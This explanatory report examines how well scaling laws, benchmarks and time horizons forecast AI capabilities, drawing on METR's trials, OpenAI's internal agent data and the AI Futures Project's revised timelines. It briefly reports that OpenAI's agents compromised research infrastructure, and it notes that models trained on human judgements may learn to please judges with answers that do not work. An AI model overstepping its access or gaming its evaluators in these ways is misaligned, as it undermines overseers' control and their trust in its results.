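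Some irregular results may come from the experiment, so it does not follow that 61% of all tasks are unpredictable. The reanalysis compared results on ten of the tasks with those from another project and found that the pattern sometimes depended on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one project and followed a clean trend in the other. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because its models had similar losses. The trend was clearer in the other project, whose models had a wider range of losses. Better experiments might raise the 39%.

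The text used to measure loss can also change the conclusion. Researchers compared two sets of training text on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. Which set looked better depended on whether they measured loss on ordinary web text or computer code.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) predicts scores with a small neural network instead of a single formula. Hu and colleagues trained the network on records of other models' scores on 66 tasks over the course of training. Given the first 20% of a training run, it predicts scores for the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law fitted to each task. The S-shaped law had an advantage because it was given the true future losses, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict.

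The network can use the loss on each token instead of only the average, which helps because two models with the same average loss may do poorly on different tokens. But much of its advantage over the standard S-shaped law comes from using earlier scores on the task itself. On MMLU, the network's average error was 2.02 points, compared with 2.11 for a version given no losses. The S-shaped law's average error was 3.57 points, only slightly better than the 3.87 from always guessing the average MMLU score in the training records.

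The network also estimates its own uncertainty. Its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the results, close to the intended share. It correctly predicted which of two models would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time. These results are useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a training run. They are weaker evidence about forecasts of the next generation of models, because the largest model tested had 12 billion parameters and the network had already seen part of each run.

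*Small-Scale Experiments* is more optimistic about loss. It argues that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they trained on the same data, even if they differ in size, design or training settings. The paper mostly assumes this, based on a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. In its own small check, two language model designs fell on the same curve when the researchers plotted accuracy against loss on several easy tasks. The largest of these models had only 134 million parameters.

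The claim is compatible with the 39% result. If all models follow the same curve, a developer can choose the design that reaches a given loss with the least compute without knowing the curve's shape, but a forecaster needs to know that shape, including at losses no model has reached yet. *Small-Scale Experiments* acknowledges that its method is limited in predicting the results of large-scale training, and that changing the training data breaks the link between loss and capability. Since competing companies train on different data, equal loss would be weak evidence that two of their models are equally capable.

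### What the pretraining laws left out

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws cover only pretraining. Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model's size, the amount of pretraining text and the pretraining loss stay the same while its test scores rise. A forecaster who uses only those three quantities cannot predict the rise.

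Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, show how much this matters on different tests. They collected scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed after all their later training. At 10^24 operations, a little under twice Chinchilla's budget, the estimate is 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54% on the hardest problems from MATH.

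They then checked whether a boundary fitted to older models still held for newer ones. It did on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the mathematics problems, the boundary kept rising. The best score among models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%.

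Those figures control for model size but not training text, so more or better pretraining data may account for part of the rise. Models that had only been pretrained scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. This suggests that later training matters a great deal in mathematics. A law based on pretraining compute can therefore remain accurate for knowledge while becoming badly out of date for mathematics.

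The study combines all types of training after pretraining, so it cannot show how much reinforcement learning alone contributed. It also covers only pretraining compute, although reinforcement learning uses compute too. Two developers that use the same amount of compute for pretraining may use very different amounts afterwards.

The original scaling laws also leave out the compute a model uses to answer a question. By Kaplan's estimate, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 7 × 10^13 operations to write a 500-token answer, and about a hundred times as many if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. Its pretraining loss is the same in both cases. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, around the time progress on benchmarks sped up, combine this extra compute with reinforcement learning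 that teaches them to use it.

A developer can also spend the compute on repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 97% chance in 32. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. On FrontierMath, GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. With a 29% chance on every problem in every run, it would have solved almost all of them. Outside a test, someone also has to recognise which attempt is right.

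The best model to train also depends on how much it will be used. Hoffmann's rule finds the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't count the compute needed to run the model afterwards. According to the corrected equation, a model with 35 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or just over 100 per parameter. Training it would take about 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but each token it processed afterwards would take half as much. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have used less compute in total. A company that expects heavy use therefore has good reason to train a smaller model on more tokens than the rule recommends, and that choice isn't evidence that the rule describes training incorrectly.

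A fuller law would need at least four inputs: the size of the model, its pretraining text, the compute spent on later training and the compute spent on each answer. The boundaries that Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted reflect only the later-training methods that developers used when the models came out. If someone invents a better method, more than 2% of new models will exceed the boundary, and forecasters who keep checking will see that it needs refitting. But they can run this check only after those models exist, which is too late for anyone who used the old boundary to predict how the models would perform.

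## Why do high test scores not carry over to real work?

Even a forecaster who predicts a test score correctly must assume that a system which passes a test will do similar work about as well before drawing conclusions about real work. METR tested this assumption in 2025 with a randomised trial of programmers. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google have also published how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) succeed at jobs the companies' own staff give them.

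### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe METR's trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two Claude models then among the best available.

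The table converts the forecasts and the result to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by the developers, before the trial | 76 minutes |
| Estimate by the developers, after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The developers expected AI to save them time, but it made them 19% slower. Even after finishing the work, they believed it had made them faster.

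Becker and colleagues suggest several contributing causes. The developers already knew their code very well, the projects were large and had unwritten standards, and the AI's output was often unreliable. A simple calculation shows how these can combine. Suppose a developer spends c minutes instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its answer. The AI succeeds with probability p, and when it fails she does the task by hand in T minutes. Her expected time is

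c + (1 − p)T,

so the AI saves time only if p is greater than c/T. Let c be 30 minutes and p be 60%. A newcomer who needs 60 minutes by hand will take 54 minutes on average with the AI, a saving of 10%. An expert who needs only 40 minutes by hand will take 46 minutes, which is 15% slower. The same AI, with the same success rate, helps one person and hinders the other.

A time horizon gives only p, and only for METR's tasks. In a post answering critics of the time-horizon measure, a METR researcher says that predicting a speed-up would also require recording the time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over, because a stronger model's failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

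Passing a test is also easier than producing code that a project can use. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions METR reviewed was ready to use without changes. Some lacked adequate tests of their own, and others had poor formatting or code quality. In METR's 2026 study of SWE-bench patches, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. If that rate held for a model that scores 80%, about 40% of its patches would be acceptable. However, the models did not get comments and a chance to revise, as human contributors usually do.

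### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, concludes that newer models probably do speed developers up. METR could not reliably estimate by how much, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part in the follow-up. Others took part but withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up, since those tasks might have been randomly assigned to be done without it.

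Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would halve the time on four of them and make no difference to the rest, cutting her total from ten hours to eight. If she leaves those four out of the trial, it finds no effect. The measured speed-up also falls if the people who rely most on AI don't take part. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was larger than the raw data showed.

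Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If a developer starts three tasks together and all three finish an hour later, a trial that times each task separately records three hours, although only one has passed. She may have spent most of that hour on something else.

The 19% slowdown is therefore good evidence about experienced developers using the tools of early 2025, but poor evidence about late 2026. The trial also found that developers took about 1.5 times as long as they believed they had, and this finding is harder to set aside. In a later METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's *Featured Research* reports this result but warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. If the respondents overestimated by the same factor as the developers, the true change would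 lie between a slight loss and a gain of about a third. They may well have judged better, since they had newer tools and the survey asked about value, not time.

### What OpenAI and Google recorded

Company records avoid the problem of reluctant volunteers, because researchers use the agents in their normal work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) was the first detailed account based on such records. The company sampled a random 2% of conversations from January to July, according to a comment in a LessWrong discussion of the work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to look for evidence of whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would have needed.

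OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) reports that agents' success rates rose over the months measured, but that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same study reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

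| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

These differences complicate the comparison between March and October. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement might come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Suppose researchers at first give agents one monitoring task for every four tasks of writing code to run models, and later give them equal numbers of each. Overall success would rise from 36% to 52%, although the agents would be no better at either job. Changes in delegation can also hide progress, because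 harder tasks lower the average, and OpenAI's September figures show researchers handing over more high-level work as agents improved.

The classifier also adds uncertainty. In September, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. For example, if 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and 30 of those succeed, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 70%, depending on the other 40. The task lengths are also estimates, whereas METR has timed people on many of its shorter tasks. OpenAI changed its method for November, so the figures in the two posts may not be directly comparable.

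Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but for only one period. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the chart shows agents succeeding 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough calculation with METR's curve. The table assumes that tasks in the two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
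|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changed because the October curve is flatter. The 50% horizon is close to the length of the tasks OpenAI measured, but calculating the 80% horizon requires extending the curve to tasks about a tenth as long. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 36% instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would have been 13 minutes, the same as in March.

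### Where could a 33-fold gap come from?

Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what agents do inside AI companies. The newest models had no published METR horizon he could use, so he inferred one from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every five points on the index. The inferred horizons were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times longer than the 16 minutes and nine minutes he compared them with inside those companies.

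The rule itself adds some uncertainty. If a new model scores 12 points above the last one METR tested, its estimated horizon is 5.3 times as long if horizons double every five points, and four times as long if they double every six. That difference is too small to explain much of a 33-fold gap.

Naam allows for a large difference in familiarity with the work between the two settings. METR's baseliners are skilled but new to the code in each task, and an expert in the area may be up to ten times faster. A task that takes a baseliner nine hours might take an OpenAI researcher less than one. After a tenfold correction, the gap shrinks to 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google.

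It is uncertain how much of this correction applies, because OpenAI estimates the time "a human" would need. If that means one of its own researchers, the correction is appropriate. If it means an ordinary skilled programmer, OpenAI's times are already comparable with METR's, and something else must explain the whole gap.

More frequent failure could explain the remaining gap. For tasks on which the benchmarks predict 80% success, the last column of the table shows how low the actual success rate would have to be to produce that gap, based on the slope of the October curve above.

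| Speed of in-house experts compared with baseliners | Remaining gap at OpenAI | Success rate that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 33-fold | 28% |
| Three times as fast | 11-fold | 45% |
| Ten times as fast | 3.3-fold | 64% |

With the full correction for expertise, agents would have to fail on only 16 more tasks in every hundred than the benchmarks predict. METR's tasks differ from real jobs in ways that could easily cause this. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, their goals may change partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. METR, in a list of differences that Witkin quotes, says that few of its tasks require careful use of a limited resource and very few carry heavy penalties for mistakes. For example, an agent can usually waste computing time in METR's test without losing anything, but may fail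 if it wastes that time on a training run.

Training may widen the gap between test scores and real work. Companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that a program can grade. METR's researcher concludes that an automatically graded test will overestimate real performance unless METR makes it more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard.

Naam had already raised OpenAI's horizon to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, so unclear instructions explain less of the 33-fold gap than they otherwise would. He describes no such adjustment for Google, so unclear instructions may explain more of its 41-fold gap.

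The definition of success could matter more than expertise. METR's program accepts an answer if it passes the tests. If a stricter judge rejected half of those answers, as the maintainers did with SWE-bench patches, 80% success would become 40%. On the October curve, that is a 15-fold difference in task length. Combined with a tenfold difference in expertise, the gap would be 150-fold, far more than Naam found, so the explanations can't all apply in full. To find out which ones do, OpenAI could time its own staff on a sample of METR's tasks and have them judge the agents' answers.

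Gaps this large also appear between different kinds of tests. METR applied its method to other fields and found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models were poor at reading the screen. Task length may also be a poor guide to difficulty in paid work. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, although higher-paid jobs presumably take longer. METR's researcher still does not know why price and success were uncorrelated.

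### Is the gap growing?

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. If horizons in real work grew at that rate too, agents inside OpenAI would reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months, and a forecast of what they could do would be wrong only about the date. If horizons in real work grow more slowly, the delay gets longer and the gap keeps widening.

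| Doubling time in real work | Time to reach today's benchmark level | Gap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 33-fold |
| 5 months | 25 months | 63-fold |
| 19 months | 8 years | about 215-fold |

The second row uses the growth of OpenAI's 50% horizon between March and October, calculated above, and the third uses its 80% horizon. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's trend implied. Measured by the 50% horizon, the gap also widened, but only by about half. That horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while a doubling time of 3.6 months would have given 3.9-fold growth.

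Four months of data from one company are weak evidence for a trend, and these months were unusual. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the software that ran its training environments and brought it back with much tighter restrictions. In August, it again restricted work with Astra, its strongest model. Agents with fewer permissions may fail at tasks they could otherwise have done, and researchers may have delegated different work while they adapted. Later data could show whether growth speeds up once these effects pass.

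### Low success rates and faster research

Before Naam, a METR researcher had made part of his argument in a reply to METR's critics. The researcher wrote that a 50% time horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over every shorter task, and that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Naam credits the AI Futures Project with recognising that benchmark times and real times could differ greatly, although its original *AI 2027* scenario exceeds the companies' figures by more than 100-fold.

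Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* soon brought Naam's chart into the debate over how fast AI will change the economy, using it to answer critics who extrapolate benchmark trends to very early dates. Many forecasters drew the opposite conclusion from other evidence that month. Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* reports that the AI Futures Project and others expected faster progress after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

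Both sides could be right about their own measures, because agents that often fail can still speed up research if their failures take little effort to notice. By the earlier formula, an agent with a 46% success rate saves time whenever instructing and checking it takes less than 46% of the time the task would take by hand. For a three-hour task, the limit is about 83 minutes. A researcher can also run several agents at once. By October, OpenAI's researchers were each running the equivalent of 5.7 agent working days per calendar day, according to Infobae.

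They also said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents for three months. In another internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. These answers make it unlikely that the agents are useless, but the developers in METR's 2025 trial also thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

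The parts of research that agents cannot do may limit how much they speed up the whole. If agents do half of a project's work with no human time, and the other half takes as long as before, the project goes only twice as fast. OpenAI similarly warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become bottlenecks.

OpenAI's internal index of model capabilities shows little sign of a dramatic speed-up. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's index, TechRadar reports. The two indices use different benchmarks, so even this small difference may not be real. Research could also have become more productive while the problems became harder, leaving the rate of improvement about the same.

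### Work without quick feedback

OpenAI's researchers say that agents lack "research taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. Asked about GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

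METR has tried to test this kind of judgement directly. In one task, models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. This task may use Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of arguments that people have already rated. METR (2026) used that set to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

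Reinforcement learning may explain the weakness. A program can check within minutes whether code runs or a calculation is correct, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of coding and mathematics problems. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then experts may disagree. Developers can pay people to judge a model's answers, but this is slower and more expensive, and the model may learn to give answers that the judges like but that don't work.

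The two judgement tasks support this explanation but do not prove it. A model could also do badly because it knows too little about what METR needs, which better instructions might fix. The evaluation task is also hard, since most designs by people probably would not be useful to METR's staff either. A small test could also miss occasional successes. If METR had scored 20 designs and each had a 14% chance of being useful, it would have found no useful ones about 5% of the time.

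Models are also improving at designing evaluations. METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Apparently, a design can reach that level and still not be useful to METR. The two ratings cannot be used to calculate a doubling time, because nobody knows how far apart they are on an open-ended scale. Matt Putz, a researcher on Kinniment and colleagues' update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

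## When progress departs from the forecast, what do forecasters revise?

While Naam was arguing that benchmark-based forecasts were too fast, the AI Futures Project was moving its own forecasts earlier. The group publishes its forecasts, many of the numbers behind them and its reasons for changing them, so we can see what it revised after each surprise. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI systems automate all coding around the start of 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario, but by November 2026 the group had concluded that one important part of the scenario was happening five months early.

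### Measuring the pace of a scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, gave each numerical prediction a "pace". A pace of 1 means that progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. A simple way to calculate it is

pace = months predicted ÷ months taken.

OpenAI had a valuation of $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so the actual pace was 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, of the forecast pace.

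The estimated pace of progress can depend on the method of calculation. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or 0.19 times the predicted pace. Measuring how long the score took to pass 85% gives a higher figure. The record was 80.9% at the end of 2025 and 93.9% in April 2026, so the rise took nine to 12 months instead of about three, or 0.25 to 0.33 times the predicted pace.

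For time horizons, the forecast's accuracy depends on which version is judged. The group's original graph mistakenly showed faster growth than its model implied. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model. The first figure is the fairer way to judge what readers saw in April 2025, but the second is a better test of the theory.

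Lifland and Kokotajlo then combined the grades. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To see how the two methods can differ, suppose a scenario contains six predictions about computing power with a pace of 1 each, one about benchmarks with a pace of 0.2, and one about valuations with a pace of 0.3. The mean is 0.5 over the three categories but about 0.81 over the eight predictions, because computing power counts six times in the second calculation.

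| Way of averaging | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the three categories | 0.50 |
| Mean of the eight predictions | 0.81 |
| Median of the eight predictions | 1.00 |

Six of the predictions are about computing power, so they dominate the last two results. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category average, which avoids this but gives the only prediction about valuations as much weight as all six about computing power combined. The 65% figure therefore depends partly on how they sorted their predictions into categories.

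The scenario's final stage starts about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after. If progress continues at 65% of the forecast pace, these become about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In July 2026, they added a note that preliminary analysis of newer data put the pace at about 75%. If both figures are averages since April 2025, actual progress had covered about 6.5 months of the scenario by February and 11.25 months by July. The recent pace was therefore about 95%, so progress was still behind the scenario but had almost stopped falling further behind.

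### New data, new parameters and a new model

The group's main forecast in early 2026 was for what it calls an Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table shows the dates by which two of the forecasters gave it a 50% chance of arriving.

| | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
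| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists four main reasons for the April change. The forecasters switched to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered, from three years to one, the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need.

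A rough calculation shows how much the last two changes matter. The longest 80% horizon that spring was about 1.5 hours, and a year of work is about 2,000 hours. If the doubling time stayed constant, the wait would be as follows.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 66 months | 48 months |
| 1 year | 57 months | 42 months |

The faster doubling time shortens the wait by 15 to 18 months, and the lower requirement shortens it by six to nine. Even the shortest wait ends in late 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's new median. His forecast is earlier because the full model also allows growth to speed up.

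The group had little choice about revising the doubling time after the new scores, but the scores did not determine the new value. On version 1.1, horizons had grown much faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019, so forecasters had to decide how much weight to give each period, and Kokotajlo and Lifland chose different numbers from the same data. Kokotajlo's change to the requirement for an Automated Coder, from three years to one, was almost entirely judgement. He made it because Opus 4.6 impressed him, and nobody can check the requirement until an Automated Coder exists.

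In August, the group changed the structure of the model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added two other ways to forecast when one will arrive. One uses AI company revenue, and the other, which they preferred, uses the uplift AI gives software engineers.

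Their simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. If U is the uplift now, V is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide and d is the doubling time, then

months until arrival = d × log₂((V − 1)/(U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for today's uplift (U), 20x for the target uplift (V) and five months for the gain's doubling time (d). The gain is the uplift minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which from August 2026 gives May 2028. This date depends heavily on the estimate of today's uplift.

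| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of a METR study | spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4x | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

By contrast, raising V from 20x to 32x (the full model's median) delays arrival by less than four months. The new method therefore depends less on an end point that nobody can observe and more on a present value that is hard to measure.

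The figures from METR's follow-up trial are probably too low, since keen AI users tended to avoid it, and those from the staff survey may be too high. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and concluded that its results gave little evidence about overall risk. Under one meaning of a 4x uplift, described in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI would be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considers that very unlikely.

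Staff reports also influenced the doubling time. The multiplier that staff reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

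The uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. The forecasters still disagreed widely. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. The group also graded *AI 2027* again and found that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace it had forecast.

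### A new trend, or a few good models?

Forecasters who extend a trend also have to notice when it changes. Epoch AI looked for a change by fitting several curves to past results and comparing how well each predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

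Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the faster trend on its index to early 2024, when many people thought pretraining had stopped producing large gains. Reasoning models did not arrive until late that year. But the estimate is based on so few record-setting models that it could easily be several months off.

The small number of models also explains why forecasters could not be confident of the change in early 2025. Suppose the index had been rising by 8 points a year and began to rise by 14 in early 2024, with a new record every three months and a standard deviation of 3 points around the trend. After one year, a forecaster's estimate of the new rate would have a standard error of 3.8 points a year. The difference of 6 points a year is only 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in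 nine. After two years, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points a year, and chance becomes a very unlikely explanation.

Searching for a change across many dates and several measures raises the chance of finding a false one. Forecasters can also err by reacting at once. For example, respondents to the AI Digest survey who forecast FrontierMath scores just after the o3 announcement overestimated them.

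The same difficulty arose again in spring 2026. Todd reports outside estimates that put Claude Mythos on the post-2024 trend on Epoch AI's index. But Mythos Preview was above the company's long-term trend on Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably uses a larger set of internal benchmarks. One strong model could reflect a lasting acceleration, a single jump or a difference between the two sets of tests.

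### METR's study inside Anthropic

Unreleased models could help settle the question, and METR studied some. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement behind METR's report of 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

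METR found that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

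Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. Zvi points out that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate.

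The forecast for the following year depends on whether the rate of progress has changed or there was a single jump. Suppose an index that normally rises by 10 points a year gains 19. If the rate has changed, the index will gain another 19 points the next year, but if the extra 9 points were a single jump, it will gain 10. The unreleased models make a single jump less likely, but three models from a four-month period are too few to rule out a temporary run of good results.

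METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. A rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one, so the speed-up from AI alone would be

1 + 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 1.7.

Both numbers are uncertain. The table shows the speed-up from AI under other combinations.

| Total speed-up | AI causes 50% of it | AI causes 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
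| 3x | 2x | 2.6x |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Interviews and surveys were consistent with a large effect from AI. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

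Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would have let outsiders check METR's reasoning, but it might not have settled the argument.

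The study showed that Anthropic's public account had been too cautious. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

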